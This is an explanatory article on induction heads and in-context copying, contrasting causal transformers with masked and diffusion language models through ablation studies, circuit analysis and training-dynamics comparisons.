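# Induction heads and in-context copying in masked and diffusion language models

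## Induction heads, and why filling in blanks changes the problem

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. If the latest stretch of text has occurred before, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever came next there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described induction heads, in two-layer models. Researchers have been interested in them since then because copying from the input is the simplest case of in-context learning, which is any improvement in prediction that comes from the input rather than from a change to the model's weights.

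Most of what researchers know about induction heads concerns causal models, which read from left to right and predict the next token. Other models, including the text encoder BERT, many models of protein sequences and the newer diffusion language models, learn by filling in blanks. They are trained to predict hidden parts of a text from what remains on both sides. Results on causal models do not automatically apply to them, because the copying circuit in a causal model relies on the token just before the prediction always being visible and the passage to copy from always coming earlier in the text. When a model fills in a blank, the token before it may also be hidden, and the passage to copy from may come later.

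### What an attention head computes

A preprocessing step splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. A transformer starts with a vector for each token, called its embedding, and keeps one running vector, the residual stream, at every position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns each vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

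Attention heads move information between positions. A layer has several of them working in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, a head computes

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k)}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query of position $i$, and $W_K x_j$ is the key of position $j$. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is large when the query and key point in similar directions. The head then adds $h_i$, a weighted mix of information from the positions it attends to, to the residual stream at position $i$. The sums run only over positions up to $i$ in a causal model, but over the whole input in a model with attention in both directions.

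The four matrices occur only in two products, and Elhage and colleagues built their analysis on this fact. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK half of the head, determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV half, determines what it writes once it attends there. Because the two halves can respond to different things, a head can pick out a position by one property and copy another property from it, which is what induction requires.

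### The circuit in a causal model

A good guess for the next word in "Quill paid Marlow twice and Quill paid" is "Marlow". With one token per word, a causal model with an induction circuit predicts it as follows.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and writes that neighbour's identity into the residual stream. Position 3 now holds both its own token, "Marlow", and the identity of the token before it, "paid". In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 7 from the token there, "paid", and compares it with the previous-token information at all earlier positions. Position 3 matches, so the head attends to it. The OV half then copies "Marlow" and raises its logit at position 7, where a causal model predicts the token at position 8.

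The algebra is short. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$, and let $P$ be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. After the early layer, the residual stream at position $j$ contains the term $P e_{j-1}$. The induction head's attention score therefore contains

$$e_i^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K P \; e_{j-1},$$

and if training has shaped the matrix in the middle so that this number is large when the two tokens are the same, the head attends to every position whose predecessor equals the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because an earlier head's output enters the later head's key. In Q-composition the earlier output enters the query instead. In V-composition it enters the content that the later head moves, and has no effect on where that head attends.

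A single attention layer cannot implement an induction head. The attention score between two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions, and in the first layer those vectors hold only the tokens and their places in the sequence. The score therefore cannot depend on the token just before the source. One-layer models instead learn fixed patterns in which an earlier token A makes C more likely after B, whether or not C has followed B in the current text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation by letting each head blend the key of every position with the key of the position before it, which supplies the missing information without an extra layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training.

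Elhage and colleagues checked that the heads match and copy, rather than relying on which words usually follow which, by running their two-layer model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places. Repeated random sequences have been the standard test since. After finding a bug in the code that measured composition, the team reported that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which complicated the simple account of one previous-token head feeding the induction heads.

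Models can also produce this behaviour through Q-composition instead of K-composition. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, a causal model that OpenAI released in 2019. An early head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their position in the text, rather than their neighbours. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the result. So even in causal models, we can't tell which circuit a head uses just from seeing it copy correctly.

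### Copying, in-context learning and kinds of evidence

Identifying the circuit from the weights is impractical for large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current or recent tokens (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They then asked how much of in-context learning these heads account for, measuring in-context learning as the drop in a model's prediction error from the 50th token of a text to the 500th.

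Across 34 causal models, this quantity jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, within a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. (A nat is a unit of log probability, and a gain of 0.4 nats makes the correct token about one and a half times as probable.) Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change. The researchers also removed heads one at a time (ablation) in the small models, and found that nearly all in-context learning in the attention-only ones came from the induction heads. Attention-only models lack the feed-forward layers, or MLPs, that process each position by itself in an ordinary transformer.

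"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is sometimes remembered as having shown more than it did. It reports no ablations for its full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. It rates the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, moderate and causal in small models with MLPs, and only correlational in large models.

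"In-context learning" also has two senses here. Olsson and colleagues measured the broad one, the fall in error as the context grows. The other is few-shot learning, in which the input contains worked examples of a task and the model has to handle a new case. Exact copying is narrower than either, but it can solve some few-shot tasks on its own. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer causal transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image from one of the same two classes. They drew new labels for every sequence, so the model could answer only by finding the matching image and copying its label. Induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

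In other few-shot tasks, such as in-context linear regression, the model may have no answer to copy. The input lists pairs of numbers related by a hidden linear rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new number. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, found that diffusion models trained with ordinary random masking did not reliably learn this task, while causal models trained on it stably. Olsson and colleagues found looser matches, between exact copying and having nothing to copy, in a 40-layer model. One head that copied random sequences also attended, across English, French and German versions of a text, to the word that should come next in translation. This makes it plausible that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning in general, but it does not measure how much.

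Evidence about heads also varies in strength. The easiest kind to collect is the attention pattern, a record of where a head attends on some input. An induction head's pattern is informative because the head attends to the token it is about to promote. But attention patterns can also be misleading. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a previous-token head's pattern doesn't show its role in induction, even though induction heads depend on it entirely. Some heads also attend to a default token when they find no match, and the vector they move from it is close to zero, so a large attention weight may transfer almost no information.

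Ablation, which deletes a head or replaces its output with an average, tests directly whether the model needs the head. A large drop in accuracy is good evidence that the head matters, but the absence of a drop is poor evidence that it doesn't, because other heads may do the same job. In the image-labelling model of Singh and colleagues, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head barely changed it. Accuracy also stayed near 98% when the strongest was the only second-layer head left on, so the other heads together did about as well as the strongest did alone.

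### Three ways of training on damaged text

A causal model learns by minimising $-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$, the surprise at each token given the ones before it. Because it sees only earlier positions, it can't see the token it is predicting. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) explained in *BERT* that if a model could attend in both directions, each word could indirectly "see itself" through the other positions, and prediction would become trivial. They therefore hid some of the words.

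BERT is trained by **masked language modelling**. It learns to recover 15% of the tokens, chosen at random. Of these, 80% are replaced with a special mask token, 10% are replaced with a random token, and 10% are left unchanged. Devlin and colleagues included the last two groups to reduce the mismatch between training and later use, when the mask token never appears. The loss covers only the chosen positions. About 1.5% of BERT's training input is therefore random tokens that nothing marks as wrong.

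**Masked diffusion** hides tokens at every rate instead of one. In the version that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used to train LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, each training step draws a mask rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right].$$

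Here $x_0$ is the clean text of $L$ tokens, $x_t$ is the same text after masking, M is the mask token, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ picks out the masked positions. At mask rate $t$ about $tL$ tokens are masked, so without the factor $1/t$ a heavily masked text would count for far more than a lightly masked one.

With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which makes the trained model a proper generative model. To generate text, it starts from a row of masks, predicts every masked token at once, keeps some of the predictions, masks the rest again, and repeats until no masks are left. LLaDA can keep the predictions with the highest confidence.

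Masked diffusion is a small step from BERT. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, showed that the diffusion loss is a weighted average of masked-language-modelling losses at different mask rates. *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026) turns pretrained masked language models into text generators. Findings about copying in one kind of model should therefore be relevant to the other, though BERT was trained only on lightly masked text.

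**Uniform-noise diffusion** departs further. The noising rule in Sahoo and colleagues is general enough to show how. At noise level $t$, a token $x$ becomes a draw from the distribution

$$\alpha_t\, x + (1-\alpha_t)\,\pi ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the noise grows, and $\pi$ is whatever the text dissolves into. Putting all of $\pi$ on the mask token gives masked diffusion. Spreading it evenly over the vocabulary gives uniform noise, in which random tokens replace the originals and any token in the input may be false. The model then has to work out which tokens to distrust as well as what should replace them.

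### What is different at a blank

If we hide a word in the first half of the example, we get "Quill paid ___ twice and Quill paid Marlow twice". The missing word is visible at position 8. Researchers call this the source position, the place in the other copy of a repeated passage where the missing token appears. A causal model predicting position 3 cannot use it because it comes later.

The more awkward change is to the query. In the causal circuit, the query comes from the current token, "paid", whose embedding is available from the start. A masked model predicts each blank at the blank's own position, which holds only the mask token. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, stress that all masks share one embedding, so before any head has acted, two blanks in different sentences differ only in position. A query built from that embedding can't single out a matching passage,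 so early heads must first write information about the surrounding words into the blank.

If a previous-token head does this, using the same matrix $P$ as before, the useful part of the attention score becomes

$$(P e_{i-1})^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, (P e_{j-1}).$$

The blank and position 8 now both carry a tag marking "paid" as the preceding token, so the query at the blank matches the key at position 8. A copying circuit of this form needs both Q-composition and K-composition, while the minimal causal circuit needs only K-composition. It still needs two layers, because the query and the key each depend on the output of an earlier layer.

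Context to the right of the blank gives the model another clue. A next-token head, which a causal model cannot have, could write the identity of the right neighbour into each position. A later head could then match on "twice" as well as "paid". This matters whenever the left neighbour is ambiguous. If the text also says that Quill paid Oberon late, "paid" fits two sources, and only the word after the blank distinguishes them.

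These clues are less dependable than in a causal model, however, because the neighbouring tokens may also be masked. If each token is masked independently with probability $t$, at least one of the two immediate neighbours is visible with probability $1-t^2$. This probability is 98% at BERT's masking rate of 15%, but only 19% at a rate of 90%. Masked diffusion models are trained at both rates and every rate in between.

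Catruna and Radoi distinguish three possible results of training. First, a masked model might learn the one-sided circuit of causal models, changed only as much as filling in blanks requires. Its training does not rule this out, since the left neighbour alone is often enough to fill the blank. Second, it might learn a two-sided version, which matches on either neighbour and copies from earlier or later text alike. Third, it might do something different from both.

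The last possibility is worth considering because attention in both directions allows forms of copying that causal models lack. Suppose a next-token head has written "Marlow" into the position of the second "paid". A later head at the blank could then attend to that "paid", which matches the word to the left of the blank, and copy "Marlow" from there by V-composition, without attending to the source. A causal model can't do this, because the position of "paid" can't receive information from the word after it.

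Experiments can distinguish between the candidates. Removing the right neighbour would not hurt a purely one-sided circuit. In the V-composition route, attention would land beside the source position instead of on it. Any circuit that copies only from earlier text would fail on the sentence about Quill and Marlow, where the answer comes after the blank. Catruna and Radoi analysed small masked diffusion models head by head and found that the circuit was two-sided.

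## The two-sided copying circuit in small masked diffusion models

The evidence for a two-sided circuit comes from one study, which Catruna and Radoi published in July 2026. They located the heads involved in copying, removed some of them, and worked out the matching rule from the weights. In their models, heads in the first layer tag every position with the identities of the tokens to its left and right. Heads in the second layer then attend from a blank to a position with the same tags and copy the token there.

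### The models and the test

The models have one, two or three layers, with 16 attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The residual stream has 512 dimensions and each head has 32, so a layer has about a million weights. Catruna and Radoi trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, for 250,000 steps of 128 sequences, each 512 tokens long, or about 16 billion tokens. That is a lot of text for models of this size, but interpretability researchers often overtrain small models on purpose.

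Each batch had a noise level $t$ drawn between 1 and 100, which set the probability of masking each token to $1-\cos(\pi t/200)$. This probability rises slowly at first, so half of the noise levels mask less than 30% of the text, while the highest mask nearly all of it. The models receive no direct information about $t$.

As in work on causal models, the test uses repeated random sequences, each made of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 again. Catruna and Radoi masked 26 non-adjacent tokens in one copy and left the other intact. The masked tokens are in the second copy in the forward test and in the first copy in the reverse test. With 128 sequences, this gives 3,328 predictions in each direction.

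The induction score in this study is a gain in log probability. For a blank whose correct token is $A$, it is

$$\log p(A \mid \text{repeated sequence}) - \log p(A \mid \text{non-repeated control}),$$

averaged over all blanks. The control has its blanks in the same places but contains no second copy to consult. A score of 0 means that the repetition was no help, and a score of 2.3 nats means that it made the correct token about ten times as probable.

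The models use GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, plus the mask token. In the control, the input gives no information about the missing token, so on average no model can do better than a uniform guess, which has a log probability of about −10.8 nats. A model that copied perfectly would therefore score at least 10.8.

The conditions are easy in that only about 5% of the input is masked and the tokens immediately to the left and right of a blank are always visible. Copying survives much heavier masking, provided the nearest tokens stay visible. The text consists of random tokens, which are good for isolating a copying circuit. But success on them doesn't show how much the same circuit contributes on ordinary text, and Catruna and Radoi leave that question open.

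### Copying one token, step by step

Suppose the first copy contains the five tokens W X A Y R, with A at position 100. The second copy starts 256 tokens later, so A should appear again at position 356. The input there is W X ___ Y R, and the model has to fill in the blank.

In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 356 attends to position 355 and writes a vector that identifies X. A next-token head attends to position 357 and writes a vector that identifies Y. These heads select their targets by position, so they work even though position 356 holds only a mask. They do the same at every other position, so position 100 receives the same two vectors in addition to its embedding of A.

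Let $P$ and $N$ be the OV matrices of the previous-token head and the next-token head, $m$ the embedding of the mask token, and $e_A$, $e_X$ and $e_Y$ the embeddings of the three visible tokens. Leaving out position information and the other heads, the residual streams after the first layer are

$$x_{356} = m + P e_X + N e_Y, \qquad x_{100} = e_A + P e_X + N e_Y .$$

The two positions now differ only in that one holds the answer and the other holds a mask. A second-layer head with QK matrix $W = W_Q^\top W_K$ can find the source through either of two terms in its attention score,

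$$(P e_X)^\top W\,(P e_X) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (N e_Y)^\top W\,(N e_Y).$$

The head matches on the previous token if the left-hand term is large, and on the next token if the right-hand term is large. Either way, it attends from position 356 to position 100, and its OV half turns $e_A$ into a higher logit for A at the blank.

Here both the query and the key depend on first-layer heads, whereas in the minimal causal circuit only the key does. The mask embedding $m$ also enters the query and can make a head attend more to some kinds of key than others, but this effect is the same at every blank in every text. Anything in the query that is specific to this blank has to come from the heads that wrote X and Y into it.

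These steps work whichever copy comes first. If the blank is at position 100 and the answer is at position 356, the same tags match and the same heads can copy A back to the blank. So a model with this circuit should copy about equally well in both directions, and Catruna and Radoi's models do.

### Removing the neighbour heads

To find the first-layer heads, Catruna and Radoi measured how much each head attends from a blank to the tokens on its left and right. They then tested the heads by ablation, replacing one head's output with its average at that position over the non-repeated control sequences and measuring the induction score again. This removes the part of the output that depends on which tokens are present and keeps the part that doesn't depend on the input.

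The analysis covers six models, three with two layers and three with three layers. It excludes one-layer models because they never learned to copy. In each model, one previous-token head and one next-token head stood out. Removing either caused a large drop in the score, and in the run shown in full, removing any other first-layer head lowered it much less. All scores and drops in the table are in nats.

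| | Two layers, run A | Two layers, run B | Two layers, run C | Three layers, run A | Three layers, run B | Three layers, run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward score | 3.59 | 3.54 | 3.88 | 4.73 | 4.67 | 4.51 |
| Reverse score | 3.70 | 3.82 | 3.84 | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.48 |
| Drop without previous-token head | 2.10 | 2.07 | 2.47 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Drop without next-token head | 2.11 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.30 | 2.57 | 2.16 |
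| Number of induction heads | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Their attention to the source | 0.25–0.42 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.34–0.56 | 0.44–0.63 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.53–0.65 |

The drops are about 2 nats in the two-layer models and 2 to 3.3 nats in the three-layer ones. With one neighbour head removed, 1.4 to 2.4 nats of the forward score remain, so repetition still makes the correct token four to ten times as probable. In a purely one-sided circuit, one of the two removals would barely have lowered the score.

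In absolute terms, these models copy weakly. Their scores of 3.5 to 4.9 are less than half the score for perfect copying. Since the control can score no higher than −10.8 nats, the correct token's typical probability (the geometric mean over blanks) is at most about 0.3%, even in the best of the six models. That is more than a hundred times better than guessing among 50,000 tokens, but far from reliable recall. The average can also combine blanks the model fills confidently with blanks it misses altogether.

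The two drops add up to more than the whole forward score in all six models. In the first two-layer model, for example, they total 4.21 nats against a score of 3.59. If each neighbour head contributed a separate share of the score, the drops could not add up to more than the score itself. Catruna and Radoi attribute the excess to both ablations disrupting the same later step, the copying itself.

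The arithmetic of attention suggests how that could happen. The source position competes with 511 others. If those all receive the same attention score and the source's score is higher by $a$, the source gets

$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+511}$$

of the attention. An advantage of 2 gives it about 1%, an advantage of 4 about 10%, and an advantage of 6 about 44%. A clue worth 2 units is therefore almost useless on its own but very valuable on top of a clue worth 4. If a head draws on both neighbours, even unequally, losing one of them can cost more than that neighbour could have earned alone.

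### The heads that copy

In the second layer, four or five of the 16 heads in each model attend strongly from the blank to the source position. Catruna and Radoi identify these as the induction heads. These heads put between 0.25 and 0.70 of their attention on the source, while the next-highest head in the layer puts about 0.03 there. Attention spread evenly over the sequence would put 0.002 on each position.

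The gap makes it easy to tell which heads belong to the group, but a fixed cutoff could give a different grouping. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts heads that score above 0.3 on repeated random text, and finds 13 to 15 of them in ordinary language models with 1.7 billion parameters. That cutoff would exclude at least one of the group's heads in each of two small diffusion models. The number of induction heads is also a poor guide to copying ability. Models with a separate, purpose-built copying component had only four such heads in the same test but copied better.

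The heads that Catruna and Radoi found attend to the source itself. This is also evidence against the V-composition route, in which a head reads the answer from the position beside the source. The ablations in the table can't rule out that route, because removing the next-token head would disable it too.

The causal evidence is less direct for these heads than for the first-layer ones, because Catruna and Radoi report ablations only for the first layer. They identify the second-layer heads by their attention and weights. Ablating these heads one at a time might have been inconclusive, since four heads with similar functions can compensate for one another, as heads did in the image-labelling model of Singh and colleagues. Ablating all four together would be a better test.

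The last layer of the three-layer models also has heads that behave like weaker induction heads. Some read the output of the second-layer induction heads, and others read the neighbour tags directly. The main path still runs from the first layer to the second.

### What the weights show

Ablating a head removes it at every position at once, so we can't use ablation to determine whether the tag matters at the blank, at the source or at both. Catruna and Radoi therefore split the attention score into parts. After the first layer, the residual stream at any position is the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and the outputs of 16 heads. The query at the blank and the key at the source each have 18 components, so the score from the blank to the source is a sum of 324 terms, one for each pair.

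Ordinary transformers don't allow this exact split because of LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. Since the standard deviation depends on all the components, changing one head's output alters the scale of every other contribution.

Catruna and Radoi therefore trained their models with LayerNorm and then removed it. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant estimated from training data, which made the operation linear, so they could merge it into the neighbouring weight matrices. They then briefly trained the models further until they recovered. The six models in the table are the converted ones.

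Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide some independent evidence of what such a conversion does to a model. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they removed LayerNorm from every size of GPT-2 with only a small increase in prediction error. A standard method for estimating how much each head contributes directly to the output became exact in the converted GPT-2 Small, whereas it was off by about 49% on average in the original. But they warn that the converted models are internally similar to the originals, not identical. For instance, a set of neurons thought to regulate GPT-2's confidence was inactive after the conversion.

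Conversion barely changed the small diffusion models' prediction quality. The two-layer models had a perplexity of 117.5 before conversion and 117.2 after. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and for diffusion models this figure is an upper bound.) Copying in the two-layer models changed more, and their average forward score fell from 4.13 to 3.67 nats. In the three-layer models it rose from 4.47 to 4.64, which is within the variation between runs. So the original models certainly copy and probably use the same circuit, but the detailed measurements come from the converted versions.

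#### Matching

The largest terms in the split are the ones the step-by-step account predicts. Each induction head draws mainly on one side. In a head that matches on the left, the largest term pairs the previous-token head's output at the blank with its output at the source. In a head that matches on the right, the largest term pairs the next-token head's outputs at the same two positions. Across all the selected induction heads in the six models, this term adds between 2.7 and 8.3 logits to the attention score, and every other term is below 2.4.

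This is the best evidence that the query and the key both come from earlier heads. If the query came from something else, such as the mask's embedding or position, a different term would dominate.

The smaller terms probably matter too. By the formula above, a head needs an advantage of about 5.1 over a typical position to put a quarter of its attention on the source, and about 7.1 to put 70% there. If we read the terms as advantages of this kind, a term of 2.7 is too small to reach either level on its own. A head labelled as matching on the left may well get some of the rest from the right neighbour or from tokens further away.

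Real causal induction heads are also more complicated than the minimal circuit, which qualifies the contrast with causal models. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* strictly tests the textbook account on a two-layer causal model without MLPs. In the test, the induction heads receive the real text only through the paths that matter in that account, and text from an unrelated document through all the others. If the account were complete, the model would predict as well as before.

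The simpler account recovered only 35% of what the induction heads contribute. Restricting only the keys, to what the previous-token head writes about the preceding token, recovered 79%, but restricting the queries to the current token's embedding recovered only 51%. The queries in this model also relied on first-layer heads. A more detailed account, in which queries and keys draw on the last three tokens and several first-layer heads, recovered 86%.

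So causal models can use earlier heads to build their queries, and at least one does, but masked models have to. Catruna and Radoi don't report a comparable recovery figure for their circuit. Their ablations show that the neighbour heads are necessary for most of the copying, but it is unknown how much of it the described paths could produce by themselves.

#### Copying

For the OV half, Catruna and Radoi calculated what an induction head adds to every token's logit when it attends to a given token. If $U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, the effect of attending to token $t$ is

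$$U\,W_O W_V\, e_t .$$

A head that copies should raise the logit of $t$ itself. The head examined generally did this on a random sample of 26 tokens. Across the whole vocabulary, it gave the copied token the highest logit for about one source token in five.

One in five is far above chance, since the token has to outrank some 50,000 others, and the test measures only one head in isolation. Some mistakes are also expected because everything a head copies passes through its 32 dimensions, too few to keep 50,000 tokens well separated. Attending to one token therefore also raises the logits of others whose embeddings are similar in those dimensions. Several induction heads attending to the same source can partly compensate, since their errors may differ.

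The neighbour tags pass through equally narrow heads, so they must be somewhat blurred as well. This would make it harder for an induction head to tell the correct source from several hundred other positions, and may be one reason the scores stay so far below the ceiling.

### When the two sides disagree

In a repeated passage, the blank's left and right neighbours always point to the same source. Catruna and Radoi also built prompts in which they point to different sources. The blank has X on its left and Y on its right, as before, but elsewhere the text contains X A Q, which matches only on the left, and J B Y, which matches only on the right. A model that used only the left neighbour would choose A, and one that used only the right would choose B.

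The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. The log-probability difference, $\log p(A) - \log p(B)$, ranged from −0.01 to +0.32 across the six models, so A was at most about 1.4 times as probable as B. When both passages supported A, the difference was between 2.1 and 2.8, so A was eight to sixteen times as probable as B.

A model that ignored both passages would also produce a near tie, but the ablations rule this out. When Catruna and Radoi removed the previous-token head, the prediction shifted towards B, the answer that the right neighbour supports, and when they removed the next-token head, it shifted towards A. Both pathways were therefore active in the intact model, pushing the prediction in opposite directions, and either one can steer it on its own.

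The result also fits the preference for the left in the ablation figures. In four of the six models, removing the previous-token head hurts copying clearly more than removing the next-token head, and on the conflict prompts the balance leans more towards A than B. But the preference is small, and one of the three-layer models has the opposite pattern in its ablations.

Larger models may not keep the two sides so separate. The models in this study have no MLPs, so nothing between the attention layers can combine "X on the left" and "Y on the right" into a single feature that is present only when both are true. An MLP could compute such a feature, and a later head could then match on it. Such a model might treat a source that matches on only one side as no match. Almost all transformers in practical use have MLPs, so the separation into left and right pathways could be partly a result of the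 simplified design.

### How much context the heads match

Tokens beyond the immediate neighbours also matter. Catruna and Radoi built sequences in which only a short stretch around the blank matches the source, and varied its length. With no matching neighbours, the score was 0.03 nats, so having the answer somewhere in the input barely helps the model if nothing around it matches. One matching neighbour on each side raised the score to 2.28 nats, and two on each side raised it to 4.29. Longer matches added a negligible amount. The circuit in effect compares five-token windows: the answer and two neighbours on either side.

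The jump from 2.28 to 4.29 is surprising at first, because one neighbour is nearly always enough to identify the source in random text. A particular token has about a half-percent chance of recurring by accident in another stretch of 256 random tokens. Catruna and Radoi found that the second neighbour sharpens the induction heads' attention to the source. We would expect this if the source has to stand out against hundreds of other positions and each neighbour adds only a few units to its score.

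They also found first-layer heads that supply this extra information by attending two positions to the left or two to the right. Removing one of them lowers the score by 0.4 to 0.7 nats, compared with about 2 for a head that attends to an immediate neighbour. We might expect a larger drop, since the second pair of neighbours nearly doubles the score. But each ablation removes the head for only one token of the pair, and other heads may carry some of the same information.

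Induction heads in causal models match on longer contexts too. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the researchers' account of a two-layer model's queries and keys worked well only once it included the last three tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that, of two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small, one specialises in cases where at least two preceding tokens match, while the other mostly handles shorter matches. The evidence comes from inspecting the ten features most closely associated with each head, where a feature is a recurring pattern that a separately trained network found in the layer's output.

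In the diffusion models, different induction heads instead handle the left and right sides. The five-token window is unlikely to be a fixed limit. Each additional distance uses some of the first layer's 16 heads, and Catruna and Radoi expect that models with more heads and layers could learn a wider window.

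## When the circuit forms in training, and how it compares with causal models

The two-sided circuit appears suddenly during training. Catruna and Radoi trained three diffusion models and three causal models at each depth, using the same architecture, data and number of steps, and tracked each model's induction score, which is again the gain in log probability from having a second copy of the passage. Causal models have no mask token, so they read the repeated sequence unmasked and predict the same positions from the tokens to the left. The scores in this section come from the original models, which still have LayerNorm.

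### The rise in copying

In one-layer models of both kinds, the score stayed near zero throughout training. In models with two or three layers, it jumped from near zero to a level indicating strong copying after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 steps, and the jump came earlier in the diffusion models than in the matched causal ones. The score peaked at around 150,000 of the 250,000 steps. Each step covers 65,536 tokens, so the jump came after about 0.5 to 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the causal models of Olsson and colleagues.

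Both neighbours of every blank are visible in this test, so a diffusion model can combine two weak matches where a causal model has only one. The diffusion model's score would therefore rise earlier even if the heads that match on the left developed at the same pace in both kinds of model. Training curves measured with only the left side visible would show whether the heads do form earlier, but Catruna and Radoi report the left-only comparison just for trained models.

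### What the second side adds

At the end of training, the two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 nats in the forward test and 4.07 in the reverse test, a difference well within the variation between runs. The two-layer causal models scored 3.46 nats in the forward test. The reverse test can't be run on causal models.

To find out what gives the diffusion models their lead, Catruna and Radoi varied which tokens were visible within four places of the blank. They left the source copy intact and kept the number of masks constant by adding masks far from the blank where necessary. With only the left side visible, as in a causal model, the two-layer diffusion models scored 2.23 nats, meaning that repetition made the correct token about 9 times as likely. With both sides visible they scored 4.39 nats, or about 80 times as likely, which is close to the sum of the two one-sided scores. For the causal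 model, repetition made the correct token about 32 times as likely. The three-layer models showed the same pattern.

The diffusion models lost their lead and fell well behind when they had only the context available to a causal model. A better way of matching and copying should have preserved that lead, so their advantage comes from having access to more context.

The one-sided match may be weaker for at least two reasons. The diffusion models divide the same number of heads between two directions, while a causal model can use all of them for one. The query in a diffusion model also has to pass through a narrow neighbour head, which may blur it. Catruna and Radoi's comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

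The diffusion models copy better even though they seem to predict ordinary text worse. With two layers, their perplexity was 117.5, against 64.5 for the causal models, but these figures are not directly comparable. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the true gap may be smaller. A causal model also always has the complete text up to the token it predicts, while the diffusion bound gives equal weight to every mask rate, including rates at which almost nothing is visible. The cosine schedule used in training favoured lightly masked text, so the bound partly tests the diffusion models at mask rates that were less common in training.

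### How often training offers something to copy

A rough calculation shows how often each kind of training gives a model a chance to learn copying. Suppose a passage occurs exactly twice in a training text, and each token independently stays visible with probability $u$ and is masked otherwise. The previous-token pathway can fill in a masked token only if three other tokens are visible: the matching token in the other copy, the token to the left of that match, and the token to the left of the masked token. This happens with probability $u^3$.

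The next-token pathway needs the same answer and the two corresponding tokens on the right. Once the answer is visible, each pathway needs its own pair of neighbours, which are both visible with probability $u^2$. At least one pathway is therefore usable with probability

$$u\left[1-(1-u^2)^2\right] = 2u^3-u^5 .$$

When a passage appears twice, a causal model can copy only the second occurrence, apart from its first token, so it can copy about half of the tokens it predicts. A masked model can copy a larger share when less than about 31% of the text is hidden, because it can also copy from the second occurrence to the first. At heavier masking its share is smaller than the causal model's, and at a mask rate of 50% it is 22%.

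Diffusion training mixes mask rates, so we have to average. In LLaDA's loss every mask rate counts equally, and the average is

$$\int_0^1 (2u^3-u^5)\,du = \frac12-\frac16=\frac13 .$$

Catruna and Radoi instead drew one noise level per batch and averaged the loss over the masked positions, so every noise level counts equally. Their cosine schedule, $u=\cos\theta$ with $\theta$ spread evenly between 0 and $\pi/2$, gives $8/(5\pi)$, or about 0.51.

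| Training | Left neighbour only | Either neighbour | Copyable predictions per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 15% masked | 0.61 | 0.78 | 60 |
| Masked diffusion, uniform mask rate | 0.25 | 0.33 | 39 |
| Masked diffusion, cosine schedule | 0.42 | 0.51 | 37 |
| Causal model | 0.50 | – | about 256 |

The middle columns show shares of the training loss. The last column shows the average number of predictions with a usable answer if the two copies fill the whole text. That number is low for masked models because only hidden tokens count towards their loss.

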